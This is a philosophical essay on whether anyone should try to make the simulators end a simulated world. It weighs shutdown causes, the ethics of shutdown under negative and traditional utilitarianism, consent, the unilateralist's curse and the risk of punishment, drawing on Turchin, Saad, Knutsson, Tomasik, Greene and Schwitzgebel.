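Turchin and colleagues rank ten possible causes of shutdown, from most to least probable "according to our understanding":

1. The simulation overloads the computers in base reality.
2. It has reached the creation of an advanced AI, which would soon start running simulations of its own.
3. Its purpose was to study global catastrophes, and it has produced one.
4. Glitches or viruses build up.
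5. The people inside realize that they live in a simulation.
6. It has completed its task.
7. Something goes wrong outside, such as a power cut.
8. Someone shuts down a higher-level simulation that contains it.
9. Everyone in it has died, or all its natural processes have stopped.
10. It crosses some threshold that we don't know about, such as a certain amount of suffering.

They put overload first because they think it follows from the simulation argument itself. They put much less weight on people noticing glitches, since simulators could remove glitches over many runs or rewind and correct them. But they give no probabilities and no method for ranking the causes, and they admit that it is very hard to model the outside world from inside a simulation. The top two causes also overlap, since an advanced AI would end the simulation largely by overloading the computer.

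Even a correct ranking would not give her *q*, because some likely causes may be beyond her control. A power cut in base reality might be quite likely, but she can't cause one. She might conceivably contribute to an overload, glitches or widespread awareness. If the causes she can't influence are more likely than Turchin and colleagues think, the simulation will probably end sooner whatever she does, and she has less to gain by trying to end it.

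### What survival so far shows

When Turchin and colleagues were writing, people had been discussing simulations openly for about 20 years, and the world had not ended. They take this as only weak evidence that the simulators tolerate the discussion. Even if less tolerant simulators had already ended most simulations like ours, people in the remaining ones would also have seen 20 years of open discussion without a shutdown.

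One forum commenter has made a similar argument from the age of the universe. He imagines a cosmologist who has no idea how high the annual risk of shutdown is and spreads her credence evenly over the powers of ten between 1 in 10^100 and certainty. Her average estimate is then 0.434%, or about 1 in 230 per year. The commenter calculates that a universe with this risk would have a 1 in 10^75,000,000,000 chance of lasting 13.8 billion years, and concludes that the real risk must be much lower. His calculation is wrong because he raises the annual chance of shutdown, rather than the annual chance of survival, to the power of the number of years. The correct figure is about 1 in 10^26,000,000, which is still effectively zero.

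There is a more serious problem with the argument. The cosmologist doesn't believe that the risk is 1 in 230 every year. She is unsure what it is, and she gives 90% of her credence to risks below 1 in 10 billion, nearly all of them so low that the universe would almost certainly have survived. Averaged over all the risks she considers possible, the chance of lasting 13.8 billion years is about 90%. So our survival is not surprising on her view. If it counts as evidence, it should lower her average estimate for the coming year to about 1 in 3 trillion. (The commenter does not make this calculation.)

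People dispute whether our survival so far is evidence that shutdowns are uncommon, because nobody inside a simulation can look back on a completed shutdown. The commenter replies that if shutdowns were common, we should also have seen partial ones, since most kinds of disaster come in small sizes as well as large. This is not very convincing for a computer program, which someone can stop all at once. Turchin and colleagues imagine a slow shutdown in which the stars go out first, but simulators who wanted to hide a partial failure could edit our memories of it.

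The philosopher John Leslie describes a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, someone who remembers trying to end the simulation and is still here has some reason to think that her method doesn't work. The argument is less clear for the 13.8 billion years of the universe's history, because she was not alive at the start and would never have existed if the simulation had ended early.

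Those years may also never have run. The simulators could have started the simulation recently, with a made-up past. Even if they computed all of it, it may have taken them very little time. Turchin and colleagues point out that a book can cover years of a character's life in one night's reading, which they treat as a speed-up of about a thousand. If there were three levels of simulation, each a thousand times as fast as the one that runs it, 13.8 billion years here would take less than 14 years in base reality. One second there would last about 32 years here. If she makes an attempt and nothing happens, it may be that the simulators have not had time to react. (These figures apply their speed-up to our case, which they don't do.)

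Suppose, though, that the simulators would react at once and that failures do count as evidence. Take a method that she thinks has a 1% chance of working half the time, if we live in a simulation, and a 99% chance of never working. Her first attempt has a 0.5% chance of success. A method that works half the time would fail ten times in a row only once in 1,024 tries, so after ten failures she should put the chance that it works at all at about 1 in 100,000. Her eleventh attempt has a chance of about 1 in 200,000. Before she starts, she can also work out that no number of attempts will give her more than a 1% chance of success overall, and that the first seven provide more than 99% of that chance. (The example is invented.)

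Failures are much weaker evidence against a method that would work only once in a billion attempts. If she gave such a method a 1% chance of being real, a million failures would reduce that only to about 0.999%.

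## Whether a shutdown would be good or bad

*V*, the value of shutdown, compares stopping the simulation with letting it run on, so it covers only the time the simulation would have had left. Stopping it today would not undo any war or happy childhood that has already taken place.

Suppose the simulators plan to end the simulation at midnight, but someone's attempt makes them end it at noon instead. Each of 8 billion people loses twelve hours, or about 11 million years of life in total. If the simulation would otherwise have run for another fifty years with the same population, the loss is 400 billion years, over 36,000 times as much. A short remaining run therefore makes *V* far smaller, but not trivial, since 11 million years is still equal to about 137,000 eighty-year lives.

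People inside a simulation don't know when it will end. The philosopher Bradford Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, points out that even a tiny constant chance of shutdown each year lowers the value, good or bad, that we should expect from the distant future. At 1% a year, a simulation has about 100 years left on average, and at 10% about ten. But someone who is unsure of the yearly chance should not simply average her estimates. If she thinks it is equally likely to be one in ten or one in 10,000, the average is about 5%, which suggests 20 years. The expected time left is actually about 5,000 years, nearly all of it because the risk might be low. (Saad gives no such figures.)

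### The case that it would be a catastrophe

A shutdown today would kill billions of people and interrupt whatever they were doing. Greene counts termination as "an outcome of great disutility", and most people would agree even if it were painless and unexpected, because they want to go on living.

The wish to go on living matters on several theories of what is good for a person, including some on which happiness has no value. In their introduction to ethical views that prioritize reducing suffering, Knutsson and Vinding list several reasons why death might still harm the person who dies. She may prefer to stay alive, she may have a basic interest in continuing to live, death may cut short her projects, or death may be a harm in itself. So the case against shutdown doesn't require most lives to be happy, because someone with a miserable life who wants to keep living would also lose something.

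Saad questions how much the harm a shutdown would do to us counts from an impartial point of view. Everyone alive today will die anyway, and conscious life in our universe will presumably end one day, so some last generation will have its lives and projects cut short whatever happens. We have a selfish reason to hope that it isn't ours. But Saad doubts that being the last generation would be worse for us than for a later one, which might be larger and have better lives to lose.

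Avoiding a shutdown only postpones part of the loss, but that part could also shrink if the last generation is small. If humanity dwindled over several centuries to a million people, its end would cut short a million lives instead of the 8 billion that a shutdown would cut short now. A shutdown now would also prevent all the lives that would have begun between today and that end, and if those lives would be good, an impartial observer should count their absence as a loss.

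In his Center on Long-Term Risk paper, Tomasik cites an estimate by Bostrom that the future of intelligent life from Earth might involve about 10^52 people, compared with the 8 billion alive today. *V* should not include 10^52 lives, because a shutdown can only happen in a simulation, and Tomasik thinks most simulations stop long before such a future. His reason is that simulating a planet-sized computer would probably take a computer at least as large as a planet. A future that large would mostly occur if nobody is simulating us, in which case the attempt does nothing.

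If there were even a one-in-a-billion chance that our simulators would otherwise run a future containing 10^52 lives, the expected loss from a shutdown would be 10^43 lives. But a long future could also contain suffering on the same scale, so its length increases the magnitude of *V* without determining whether *V* is positive or negative.

### The case that it would be a relief

On the strictest form of negative utilitarianism, we should minimize suffering and give happiness no weight. *V* is then the suffering a shutdown would prevent, minus any it would cause. Less strict views give happiness some weight and severe suffering much more, so on these views, whether a shutdown would be good depends on how much severe suffering lies ahead. Even a traditional utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, would want the simulation to stop if its future contained more suffering than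 happiness.

The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2019) thinks that sentient beings on Earth fare terribly overall, though not in every case. He reports how two experts rated the lifetime welfare of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. The agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood gave beef cattle 6, caged laying hens −8, and chickens raised for meat 3. Sara Shields, an animal welfare expert, gave them 2, −7, and −8. Knutsson acknowledges that these scores are judgment calls, and the two experts disagreed about whether the life of a chicken raised for meat is worth living. For wild animals, he relies on the argument that many species have large numbers of young, most of which die early.

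Including animals could make *V* much larger than in the earlier examples, which counted only people. But the simulators may not have simulated the animals in enough detail for them to feel anything. If a flock of birds is only a moving pattern in the sky, stopping the simulation spares no birds. Someone who wants a shutdown mainly for the sake of animals must therefore assume that the simulators included that much detail.

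Saad describes two futures that might be worse than no future. In one, we create digital minds whose suffering no amount of good could make up for. In the other, we send out probes that spread simple life across the galaxy, and evolution repeats its horrors on many planets. He writes that triggering a shutdown might serve as an "escape hatch" in such a world. He adds that it might be worth attempting even for someone who thinks that we are probably not in a simulation and that an attempt is even less likely to work. This seems to be the closest any author has come to recommending an attempt. But Saad is discussing a world already heading for a future worse than nothing, and few people are confident that ours is.

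He also suggests that simulators might stop a simulation for moral reasons, for instance because it contained too much suffering. If our simulators would do that, they would cut off the worst futures themselves, so trying to end the simulation would prevent less suffering.

Saad gives another argument for shutdown that applies even if the future would contain more happiness than suffering. Suppose each additional happy life adds less value the more happiness there already is, while each additional instance of suffering is as bad as the last. If we live in a simulation, the larger reality outside it probably contains a vast amount of happiness. Happiness here would then add very little value, so suffering here, which would still count in full, could outweigh a larger amount of happiness.

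This can change the sign of *V*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the value of happiness is the square root of its total amount, and that our remaining future contains 10,000 units of happiness, along with suffering that has a disvalue of 50. If nothing else exists, the happiness is worth 100, so the future is worth 50 and should go ahead. If base reality already contains a million units of happiness, our 10,000 raise the total value only from 1,000 to about 1,005. The future is then worth about −45, and stopping it would be an improvement.

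Such a rule is attractive partly because it avoids what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, the claim that for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better, much larger population whose members have lives barely worth living. But the rule also implies that whether our world should continue depends on how many strangers are happy in a reality we can't see. Someone who finds that hard to accept has a good reason to reject both the rule and this argument for shutdown.

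### The world-destruction objection

The most common objection to negative utilitarianism is that it would oblige anyone who could kill everyone, or destroy the world, to do so. Knutsson traces the objection to 1955, when Ingemar Hedenius raised it in Swedish against his own theory. R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958. In a later variation, the world has become a paradise except that somebody will have a mild, brief pain, and negative utilitarianism would require killing everyone to prevent it. The objection applies very closely to shutdown, which would kill everyone at once and probably painlessly.

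Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism has equally disturbing implications. Suppose someone could kill everyone on Earth and replace them with new beings whose total happiness would be slightly greater. A traditional utilitarian would have to say this was right if the killer had no better option, even if Earth were already a paradise without suffering. Philosophers who reject negative utilitarianism because of the world-destruction objection often prefer traditional utilitarianism, but Knutsson argues that the objection gives them no reason to.

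Knutsson considers several ways of defending either theory and finds that none works better for traditional utilitarians, and some work worse. We generally object least to killing when it prevents something bad, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker. That justification doesn't cover killing people to make room for happier ones. A utilitarian of either kind might also say that people do more good by following firm rules against killing than by calculating each time. Knutsson doesn't think this helps, because killing everyone could still be the right act in a particular case, and people might want to calculate when the stakes are enormous.

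Knutsson's reply is convincing against traditional utilitarians. It doesn't answer the objection that both theories are wrong because both could permit killing everyone, and he doesn't claim that it does.

Another defence is that killing everyone would almost never be the best option in practice. If only humans died, there would be more room for suffering wild animals, and nobody would be left to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, it could evolve again. Knutsson adds that even a nuclear war would apparently not kill everyone, and an artificial intelligence that did might go on to create far more suffering in space.

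A successful shutdown would avoid most of these problems. It would end the lives of wild animals as well as people, and once the program had stopped, nothing in it could evolve again and no machine in it could spread. Knutsson doesn't discuss shutdown, but negative utilitarians who rely on practical obstacles to explain why they would not destroy the world have fewer of them to rely on here. The remaining obstacles mostly concern what the simulators do next.

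Many people who give priority to suffering have other reasons to reject destructive acts. Knutsson and Vinding point out that thinking nothing is good in itself doesn't commit anyone to a view about how to act, so a person who thinks this can also think it wrong to destroy anything. Some combine a duty to reduce suffering with rights that protect people's lives and autonomy. Others think that being destroyed is itself bad for those destroyed, so the best outcome would be to end suffering peacefully and with everyone's agreement.

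There are strategic reasons too. Knutsson argues that negative and traditional utilitarians alike do better by compromising with people who have other values, because they are then more likely to achieve what matters most to them. The Foundational Research Institute's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* recommends taking such cooperation into account in every decision, and staying uncertain between plausible moral theories. A woman who follows that advice can't set *V* by the theory she likes best. If she gives a 70% chance to a theory on which shutdown would do 10 units of good, and 30% to one on which it would do 100 units of harm, the expected value is 7 − 30, or −23. (This assumes that she can measure both on one scale, which philosophers dispute.)

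### What the simulators might do next

If the simulators stopped our world, they would probably do something else as well, since they had a reason to run it. The discussion so far has left this out.

They might run it again. Greene notes that programmers today find it simpler and safer to terminate a faulty program and restart it than to let it modify itself. If the simulators resumed our world from a copy saved just before the attempt, the attempt would simply have failed. If they abandoned it and started a new run from the beginning, the result could be much worse than a failure. Suppose a simulation began a hundred years ago, with a made-up earlier past, and has fifty years to go. Shutting it down prevents fifty years of suffering, but the new run contains 150. The attempt has added a hundred years. (The example is invented.)

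Someone who thinks the lives are good would, by the same calculation, count the shutdown as a gain of a hundred years, but this gain doesn't help the people who died in the first run.

Simulators are most likely to rerun a research simulation, because researchers need many runs to compare. If they needed a fixed number of usable runs, they would have to replace any that went wrong. So someone who gets a simulation stopped by ruining its results gives the simulators a reason to run it again, which they would not have if they had stopped it out of boredom.

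The simulators might also use the computer for something else. In his Center on Long-Term Risk paper, Tomasik raises this problem for people who want to reduce suffering by reducing the number of wild animals. If we live in a simulation, fewer animals might mean less to compute, and the simulators could use the freed computing power to run more planets like ours. Most of the neurons on those planets would belong to invertebrates with short lives and possibly painful deaths.

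Tomasik gives three reassuring replies. Simulators doing research may need only a limited number of Earths, and many other uses of a computer involve little or no feeling. Also, perhaps 99% of the computing for a simulated Earth goes into things like weather and groundwater, in which case halving the amount of life would save only about 0.5% of the computing. The last reply doesn't apply to a shutdown, which would free the whole machine.

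For a person who cares only about suffering, *V* depends on how much suffering the new computations contain compared with how much the shutdown prevents. It is zero if the amounts are equal and negative if the new computations contain more. Suppose, again with invented odds, that the computer is equally likely to stand idle or to run something with three times as much suffering as the shutdown prevents. On average, the new computations then contain one and a half times as much suffering as the shutdown prevents, so she should hope the shutdown fails. But if the simulators have spare computing power, they can already run whatever they like, so stopping our world doesn't affect what else they run.

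A traditional utilitarian might welcome a shutdown, because the simulators could then replace our world with a happier one. Knutsson uses a similar case, killing everyone to make room for happier beings, as an objection to traditional utilitarianism. Such a replacement would be a practical possibility if the simulators lacked the computing power to run both worlds.

Because of this problem, someone who wants to reduce suffering might even want the simulation to continue. Tomasik suggests that we might monitor physical processes deep underground, so that the simulators have to compute them in more detail. That would leave them less computing power for simulating minds that might suffer. But using up computing power is also one way someone might try to cause a shutdown. A person who follows Tomasik's suggestion would want the simulation to use enough computing power to displace worse simulations,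 but not so much that the simulators stop it.

If the simulators are running a thousand versions of this century, stopping ours leaves 999 going. This doesn't by itself reduce *V*, just as rescuing one person from a sinking ship is worth no less because 999 others are on board. The other runs matter here only to someone who thinks that many copies of the same experience count for no more than one. On that view, stopping a run achieves almost nothing while an exact copy of it continues.

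Tomasik rejects the view that extra copies of an experience add nothing. He borrows an argument from Bostrom that if the universe is infinite, every possible state of a human brain probably exists somewhere whatever we do. In that case, if copies added nothing, nobody could cause pain, because the same pain would already exist elsewhere. Tomasik also expects simulations to differ in small details, so most of the other runs would contain near copies rather than exact ones. Anyone who also discounts near copies must accept that a horrible death is less bad if the victim's identical twin has led a very similar life and dies in the same way. Parallel runs therefore bring *V* near zero only on a view that is hard to defend.

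Finally, the simulators might move people somewhere else, as Turchin and colleagues expect in simulations that reconstruct the dead. The new place could be worse. Saad argues that if somebody made our world, its many moral defects are evidence that its maker was morally flawed or indifferent, and such a maker might give us a bad afterlife. Moving people elsewhere could therefore reverse the sign of *V* for anyone. A person who wants to end suffering might send everyone somewhere worse, and a person who dreads shutdown might be keeping them from somewhere better. Only what the shutdown changes counts, however. If the simulators move people when they die anyway, the shutdown may do little more than send everyone at once. (If the simulators punish people for the attempt itself, the harm is part of *h* and not of *V*.)

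These possibilities are a bigger problem for someone who wants a shutdown than for someone who fears one. If the simulators start another world after ours ends, the people in ours are still dead, and their deaths are as much a reason to object as before. But someone who wanted a shutdown to reduce suffering may not get that result, because the new world may contain just as much.

### Who may decide

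Saad has two warnings for anyone who concludes that *V* is positive. One is against acting too soon. A passenger on a slowly leaking ship may have good evidence that she will eventually have to jump, but she can still wait to see whether the crew fixes the leak or a lifeboat becomes free.

A calculation with my own numbers, not Saad's, shows how strong this reason to wait can be. Suppose a simulation has a hundred years left, and she thinks there is a 60% chance that every year will be one unit bad and a 40% chance that every year will be one unit good. Compared with letting it run, stopping it now has an expected value of 60 − 40, or 20. If she could wait a year and then know for certain which it was, she would stop it only in the bad case, for an expected value of 0.6 × 99, or 59.4. Waiting is better as long as her chance of finding out during that year is above about 1 in 200, because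 a year's delay lowers the expected value of stopping only from 20 to 19.8. This reason to wait disappears if she never expects to learn more, or if the simulation may end within the year.

His other warning is that many people could face the same decision. Bostrom and others have described the unilateralist's curse, which arises when many well-meaning people can each act alone in a way that affects everyone. If each relies on their own judgment, one person's mistake can decide the outcome for all. Suppose it would be wrong to stop the simulation, a thousand people know how to do it, and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 99.996%.

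The curse matters less when an attempt almost never works. Those thousand people would make about ten mistaken attempts between them, but if each had a one-in-a-billion chance of success, almost certainly nothing would happen. The curse would matter a great deal if someone found a reliable method. Publishing such a method would leave the decision to whoever is most eager to use it.

Crashing the simulators' computer makes the decision for everyone, while asking the simulators to stop leaves the decision to them. They may know far better than the person asking how long the simulation would otherwise run and what would replace it, but the people in the simulation would die, not the simulators.

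### Consent and rights

Someone who tries to cause a shutdown acts without the consent of the other 8 billion people. Many would refuse if asked, and on most views of rights their refusal would make the attempt wrong, however good the reasons for it. Even if the attempt would almost certainly fail, it exposes them all to some chance of death because of a judgment about their lives that many of them reject.

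People who suffer terribly have not consented to their suffering either. Knutsson and Vinding think this lack of consent is part of what makes severe suffering so bad. Some victims judge that nothing could make up for what is happening to them, and others, including animals, can't form a judgment. So the lack of consent counts against letting such suffering continue as well as against ending the world. But someone who objects to her suffering has not, by objecting, agreed to die, and has certainly not agreed that everyone else should.

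Under a stricter rule, from a 1979 work by Ohlsson, nobody may benefit people with acceptable lives if doing so results in someone else's death or unbearable suffering. This would rule out stopping our world so that happier people could use the computer. It might not rule out a shutdown meant to relieve people in agony, because they don't have acceptable lives.

A consequentialist can reply that we constantly expose one another to small chances of death without asking. Suppose drivers kill one person for every 100 million miles they drive. A ten-mile drive to buy ice cream then has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing somebody. If that risk is shared equally among a thousand people along the way, each has a 1 in 10 billion chance of dying. In the earlier example, *s* was 1 in 1,000 and *q* was 1 in a billion, so each person's chance of dying because of the attempt is 1 in a trillion. That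 risk is a hundred times smaller than the risk from the drive, so anyone who forbids imposing it must also forbid the drive.

In total, though, the attempt causes 80,000 times as many expected deaths as the trip. It puts 8 billion people at risk, so it causes an expected 0.008 deaths, while the trip causes an expected 0.0000001. (None of these figures comes from a source.) A consequentialist who adds up harms must count the total, not just the risk to each person, so the reply works only if the attempt's expected benefit is large enough to justify that total. Whether it is depends on *V*, which is disputed.

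Defenders of rights can also argue that driving and attempting a shutdown differ in ways that don't depend on the numbers. The driver hopes not to kill anyone, and the people she puts at risk mostly gain from living in a place where everyone may drive. The person who attempts a shutdown is trying to cause an event in which everyone dies. She may want only to end suffering, but she plans to do it by killing the people who suffer, along with everyone else. Someone who sticks pins in a doll to kill her neighbour does him no harm, but most people would still think she had done something wrong. If they are right, the attempted shutdown is wrong however small its chance of success, while an experiment that carried the same risk by accident might be permissible. A consequentialist will reply that sticking pins in the doll was not wrong, because it did not harm the neighbour.

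## When the cost of trying is negligible

The cost of trying, *c*, is negligible only if it is small compared with *s*(*qV* − *h*), the expected gain before costs. Saying "please stop the simulation" once, aloud, in an empty room takes a few seconds and hurts nobody. In the earlier example, *s* was 1 in 1,000, *q* was 1 in a billion, and 8 billion life-years were at stake, so the expected gain was 2.9 days and a few seconds would be negligible. If *s* is one in a billion instead, the expected gain is about a quarter of a second, which is less than the time it takes to say the sentence.

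### What belongs in the cost

The earlier example assumed that she could otherwise use her minute to spare somebody one minute of equally bad life. Many people could do much more good than that in a minute. Suppose a charity can spare someone a year of such a life for $100, and she earns $30 an hour. A minute's pay then buys 1.8 days of relief. The expected gain from the attempt is 1.6 times as large as the gain from donating that pay, compared with 4,200 times the alternative in the earlier example. If the charity needed only $50, she would do more good by working for another minute and donating the money.

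The same prices limit what she should spend on an attempt. At $100 for a year of relief, an expected gain of 2.9 days is worth 80 cents, so an attempt that cost a dollar would be a mistake. (These prices are invented.)

An attempt can also cause distress. She might lie awake expecting the world to end, and if she campaigns in public, other people might do the same. The expected gain of 2.9 days is about 70 hours, so frightening 70 people for an hour each would cancel it if an hour of fear is as bad as an hour of the lives she hopes to cut short.

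She may also lose people's trust. In *1% Skepticism*, a paper about living with small doubts about reality, Schwitzgebel (2015) recalls telling his dying father that there was a 99.8% chance that his father existed. He felt that the remark distanced them from each other, and he has found it hard to forgive himself. He thinks that saying we might all be in a short-lived simulation together is different, and can even be friendly. But she would be telling her friends that she hopes to end their world, as well as sharing a doubt about it.

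Working out whether to make an attempt also takes time. Schwitzgebel suggests that he can simply disregard a remote possibility if agonizing over it is burdensome enough. This is a good reason not to start the calculation, but it is no reason to forgo the attempt after finishing it, because the time is gone either way.

### How much effort a small chance can justify

If 8 billion life-years are at stake and *h* is zero, she can work out how likely success must be to justify a given amount of effort. The table again assumes that the people making the attempt could instead spare others the same amount of equally bad life.

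| Effort | Break-even *s* × *q* | Break-even *q* if *s* is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 2.4 in 10^16 | 1 in 4 trillion |
| One day | 3.4 in 10^13 | 1 in 2.9 billion |
| One person for a year | 1.25 in 10 billion | 1 in 8 million |
| 1,000 people for a year | 1.25 in 10 million | 1 in 8,000 |

No source gives the figures in this paragraph. If *q* is 1 in a billion, a day's effort is only just worth making, but a week's is not. A project that employed 1,000 people for a year would need a chance of success 125,000 times as high.

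A bigger project might be more likely to work. Even if those 1,000 people raised *q* a thousandfold, to 1 in a million, they would still fall short of breaking even by a factor of 125. If the simulation had a hundred years left instead of one, all the break-even figures would be a hundred times lower. But a simulation that has survived everything people have done so far, and will last another century, may also be harder to stop.

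So the argument from negligible cost applies to gestures that take minutes or hours, but not to building enormous computers or running a worldwide campaign, which are more plausible ways to cause a shutdown.

### Acts that hurt someone

If we do not live in a simulation, making a spoken request or watching the water in the shower harms nobody. An act that injures someone does harm either way, but it helps only if we live in a simulation and the attempt works. Suppose an attempt would leave one person in pain for six weeks, and each day of pain is as bad as a day of the lives in the example. The harm would then be about 14 times the expected gain, and there would be only a one-in-a-trillion chance that the person's suffering achieved anything.

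She could reverse this result by raising *q* to 1 in 10 million, which would make the expected gain about 290 days. No observation would prove her wrong, which is a reason to distrust the calculation. The pain is nearly certain, while the benefit depends on guesses about simulators. A bad guess usually wastes only a few seconds if the attempt is a spoken request, but if the attempt hurts someone, that person suffers for no benefit. Most views of rights would forbid such an attempt without any calculation.

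Doubting that the people around her are real would make little difference here. If she assigns the same 0.2% chance to their not existing, six weeks of expected pain shrinks by only about two hours. Schwitzgebel considers how a doubt of that size would affect his treatment of others, and he finds even the slight selfishness it could justify unwelcome.

Killing somebody would not end a simulation anyway. More than 100,000 people die every day, and if we live in a simulation, those deaths have not ended it. One more death would not strain the simulators' computer, and would probably reduce its workload slightly. Even if the simulators stop simulations that contain too much suffering, they have tolerated all the suffering so far, and one person could add almost nothing to that total.

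The same is true of suicide and self-harm. The simulation would keep running for everyone else, and the person's loved ones would grieve. Anyone thinking of hurting themselves should talk to a doctor, a crisis line or someone they trust, whatever they believe about simulations.

### Why a free attempt can still be a bad bet

Suppose the attempt costs nothing. If there is no simulation, nothing happens, but if there is one, somebody might hear the request and do something other than stop the simulation. *h* measures the harm from such a response, which can make the attempt a mistake even when it costs nothing.

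One possibility is punishment. A simulated person has no natural lifespan, so a punishment could last for as long as the simulators kept computing it. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that they would react to the request by giving her 10 million years of misery. That makes *h* equal to 10 life-years, while *qV* in the example is only 8. The difference is −2, and multiplying it by an *s* of 1 in 1,000 gives an expected loss of about 17.5 hours. In 999 cases out of 1,000 there is no simulation and her request is harmless, but she should still keep quiet. (The odds are again invented.)

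Bostrom thinks simulators could conceivably reward people for how they behave, perhaps by familiar moral standards, since the simulators might be descended from people who held them. By those standards, trying to kill everyone is about the worst thing a person can do. Asking the simulators to consider stopping the simulation might not count as trying to kill anyone, so it is probably safer than trying to crash their computer.

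Schwitzgebel argues that such remote possibilities roughly cancel out. He can imagine an unlikely god who would punish an act and another who would reward it, and he sees no reason to expect the punishments to outweigh the rewards. His argument is convincing for his own example, weeding a garden, but less so for sabotage, because the owner of a computer has an obvious reason to dislike people who try to break it.

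The simulators could also make our world worse without intending to punish anyone. They might respond to an attempted overload by preventing us from using much computing power, as Bostrom suggests they could. We would then lose the other benefits of that computing power, such as help with designing medicines. Or the simulators' computer might keep running with errors that made life worse for the people inside.

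Nobody can list every possible response, but she can work out how bad the unexpected ones would have to be to cancel the benefit. Suppose that if the attempt has any effect, there is a one in ten chance that the effect is shutdown and a nine in ten chance that it is something else. If *q*, the chance of shutdown, is one in a billion, then the chance of something else is nine in a billion. Those other effects would cancel the benefit if they made the remaining year 11% worse for everyone on average. They could also make the year better, in which case *h* would be negative and she would have another reason to try.

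Making the attempt more conspicuous doesn't solve this problem, because it raises the chance that the simulators will react in some other way as well as the chance that they will stop the simulation. If being noticed has negative expected value, doubling the chance of it doubles the expected loss. *Don't Fear The Simulators* holds that we should expect the simulators to monitor us already, and if they do, she may gain very little by being more conspicuous.

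She could instead ask them to stop the simulation only if that would be better for the people inside. Simulators who cared about us could then ignore the request if she was wrong about *V*. But they could make that judgment without her, so the safer wording probably also makes the request less likely to change anything.

### Greene's rule for dangerous experiments

Greene argues against experiments that test whether we live in a simulation by comparing them to Russian roulette, which is harmless if the gun is empty. He combines this comparison with what he calls the scientific-conduct premise, which holds that it is irrational to run an experiment unless it is exceedingly improbable that the experiment would destroy us.

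Greene thinks scientists already follow this rule. Before the Large Hadron Collider began colliding particles at CERN, the European physics laboratory, some people feared it would create microscopic black holes and destroy the Earth. A safety group concluded that the collisions posed no threat. If it had found even a small danger, Greene argues, the physicists would have had to show that no safer research could bring similar benefits.

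He then imagines a proposal for a new experiment at the collider. It will very probably find nothing interesting, but if it succeeds, it will reveal a shocking truth about the universe and may annihilate it. He doubts anyone would tolerate this proposal, yet he thinks a test of the simulation hypothesis has much the same risks and rewards. People may be less worried about the test because the hypothesis sounds like science fiction. But the physicists who want to run it must take the hypothesis seriously to bother, so they should be the most worried.

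Suppose, to use my own example, that a physicist thinks there is a 20% chance that we live in a simulation. If we do, she thinks there is a 1% chance that her test will reveal it, and if it does, a 1% chance that the simulators will stop the simulation. The overall risk is 0.002%, twice the 0.001% that Greene mentions as perhaps enough to halt work at the collider. If her chance of being simulated were 1 in 1,000, the risk would be 1 in 10 million, which still amounts to 800 expected deaths among 8 billion people. Greene doesn't say where the limit lies.

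A large enough reward could justify the risk. The simulators might be pleased that we had found out we were in a simulation, or they might move us to a paradise when it ended. Greene compares the hope of paradise to speculative theology, because we can't predict the moral beliefs of such advanced beings. He knows of nobody who has seriously defended the experiments on these grounds.

His argument doesn't apply to philosophy, because people in base reality would come up with the same arguments about simulations. These arguments don't make a simulated history less realistic, and Bostrom agrees that they are safe for this reason. The same seems true of a spoken request, since unsimulated people might also ask for their world to end. A request is therefore unlikely to cause a shutdown by ruining the simulators' research. That eases one worry for people who fear a shutdown, but people who want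 one have to hope that the request works in some other way.

Critics of Greene object that the simulators might instead stop simulations whose inhabitants never run the test, so a rule against taking any chance of destruction would forbid both running it and not running it. This is a good objection to acting on the mere possibility of a shutdown. It doesn't apply if one danger is clearly more probable than the other, because we can then choose the less probable one.

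Greene's rule against experiments that might destroy us may not bind someone who wants a shutdown. He bases it on how terrible our destruction would be, and she disagrees with him about that. He says that rejecting this way of thinking would require a significant change in basic human values, but she has already made that change. The rule also allows experiments that are exceedingly unlikely to destroy us, which presumably includes a request with a one-in-a-trillion chance of working. It would forbid only the attempts with a real chance of success, which are the ones she would most like to make.

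A person should still be reluctant to try to end the simulation, because Saad's warning against acting too soon applies most strongly to a method that works. Physicists had a similar reason to check whether their collider could create black holes before they switched it on.

Greene also discusses the view that a shutdown would be less bad than the destruction of an unsimulated world, because other conscious beings would survive it and parallel simulations might contain people very like us. He replies that the same may be true in base reality. Many cosmologists think the universe is infinite, in which case it contains other beings just like us even if there are no simulations.

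He adds that someone might even prefer a shutdown to the destruction of an unsimulated world, because she thinks the simulators should judge whether our universe should exist. That would be a reason to ask the simulators to end the simulation, but not to crash their computer.

### Choices that a small doubt can tip

Schwitzgebel is about 99% confident that the world is roughly as it seems. He gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that he is radically mistaken, for example because he is dreaming or because his world is a small simulation that someone started a few minutes ago. A large, stable simulation wouldn't make him radically mistaken, since most of his everyday beliefs would still be true in it. He puts the chance that he is in a small or unstable simulation at about 0.1%, give or take a factor of ten.

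He has acted on such a doubt. He was walking across an empty campus to borrow books about dreaming, and thought there was perhaps a 0.3% chance that he was asleep. So he spread his arms and jumped, in case he could fly. He later assigned rough values to the outcomes:

| | Dreaming (0.3%) | Awake (99.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | 50% chance of flying: +100; 50% chance of failing: −1.05 | −0.1 |
| Keep walking | −1 | 0 |

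Walking in a dream counts as a small loss because the trip is pointless. Jumping has an expected value of about +0.05 and walking about −0.003, so he was right to jump.

The result depends on how low the cost was. On these figures, jumping is better only if the chance that he is dreaming is above about 0.2%. Schwitzgebel says that his usual estimate is below 0.3%, and at 0.1% he should have kept walking. He should also have kept walking if somebody had been watching and the embarrassment had doubled the cost of failing while awake. (He doesn't calculate these cases.)

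A request for shutdown resembles the jump in being quick, harmless and almost certainly useless. But a failed request in a simulation might provoke a bad response, whereas he loses almost nothing if a jump fails in a dream. If a failed jump in a dream led to a nightmare worth −100, the good and bad outcomes would cancel, and he would have no reason to jump. So his example supports making the request only for someone who already has reason to think *h* is small.

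Schwitzgebel also enjoyed the jump, and he suggests that the fun might have made it worthwhile even if he was awake. If someone enjoys talking to the simulators, her *c* is negative, and she may have a reason to do it even if she puts *s* at zero. But that reason doesn't depend on the simulation hypothesis.

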